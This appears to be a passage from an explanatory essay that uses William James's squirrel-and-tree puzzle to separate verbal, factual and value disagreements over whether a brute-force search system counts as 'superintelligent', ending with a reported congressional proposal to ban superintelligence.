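He discusses an old example from the philosopher William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they stop using the words "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they all agree that the man was north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn and that he never got behind its back.

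Suppose Anna calls the wasteful searcher superintelligent and Ben doesn't. They may still agree that it gives better answers than any expert, tests a trillion candidates for each answer, and is too expensive to use often. If they also agree on what it will do next, they disagree only about what "superintelligent" means.

But Ben and Anna may still disagree about questions whose answers don't depend on who is right about "superintelligent". Ben may expect the searcher to fail at problems where it can't test its answers quickly, while Anna expects it to have learned enough to do well there too. They can investigate this by giving it such problems. They can also find out how much worse its answers become with a tenth of the trials, or whether it can adapt a solution when the conditions change.

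A disagreement about values might also remain. Ben may think a result deserves less admiration if it took a trillion attempts, even if he would gladly use it. More tests of the searcher wouldn't change his mind, because he already accepts the facts about it.

People can't simply drop the word "superintelligence" when a law contains it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports on a proposal in Congress to prohibit superintelligence. If such a law passed, a court would have to decide whether building the searcher was legal, even if Anna and Ben agreed on every fact about it.
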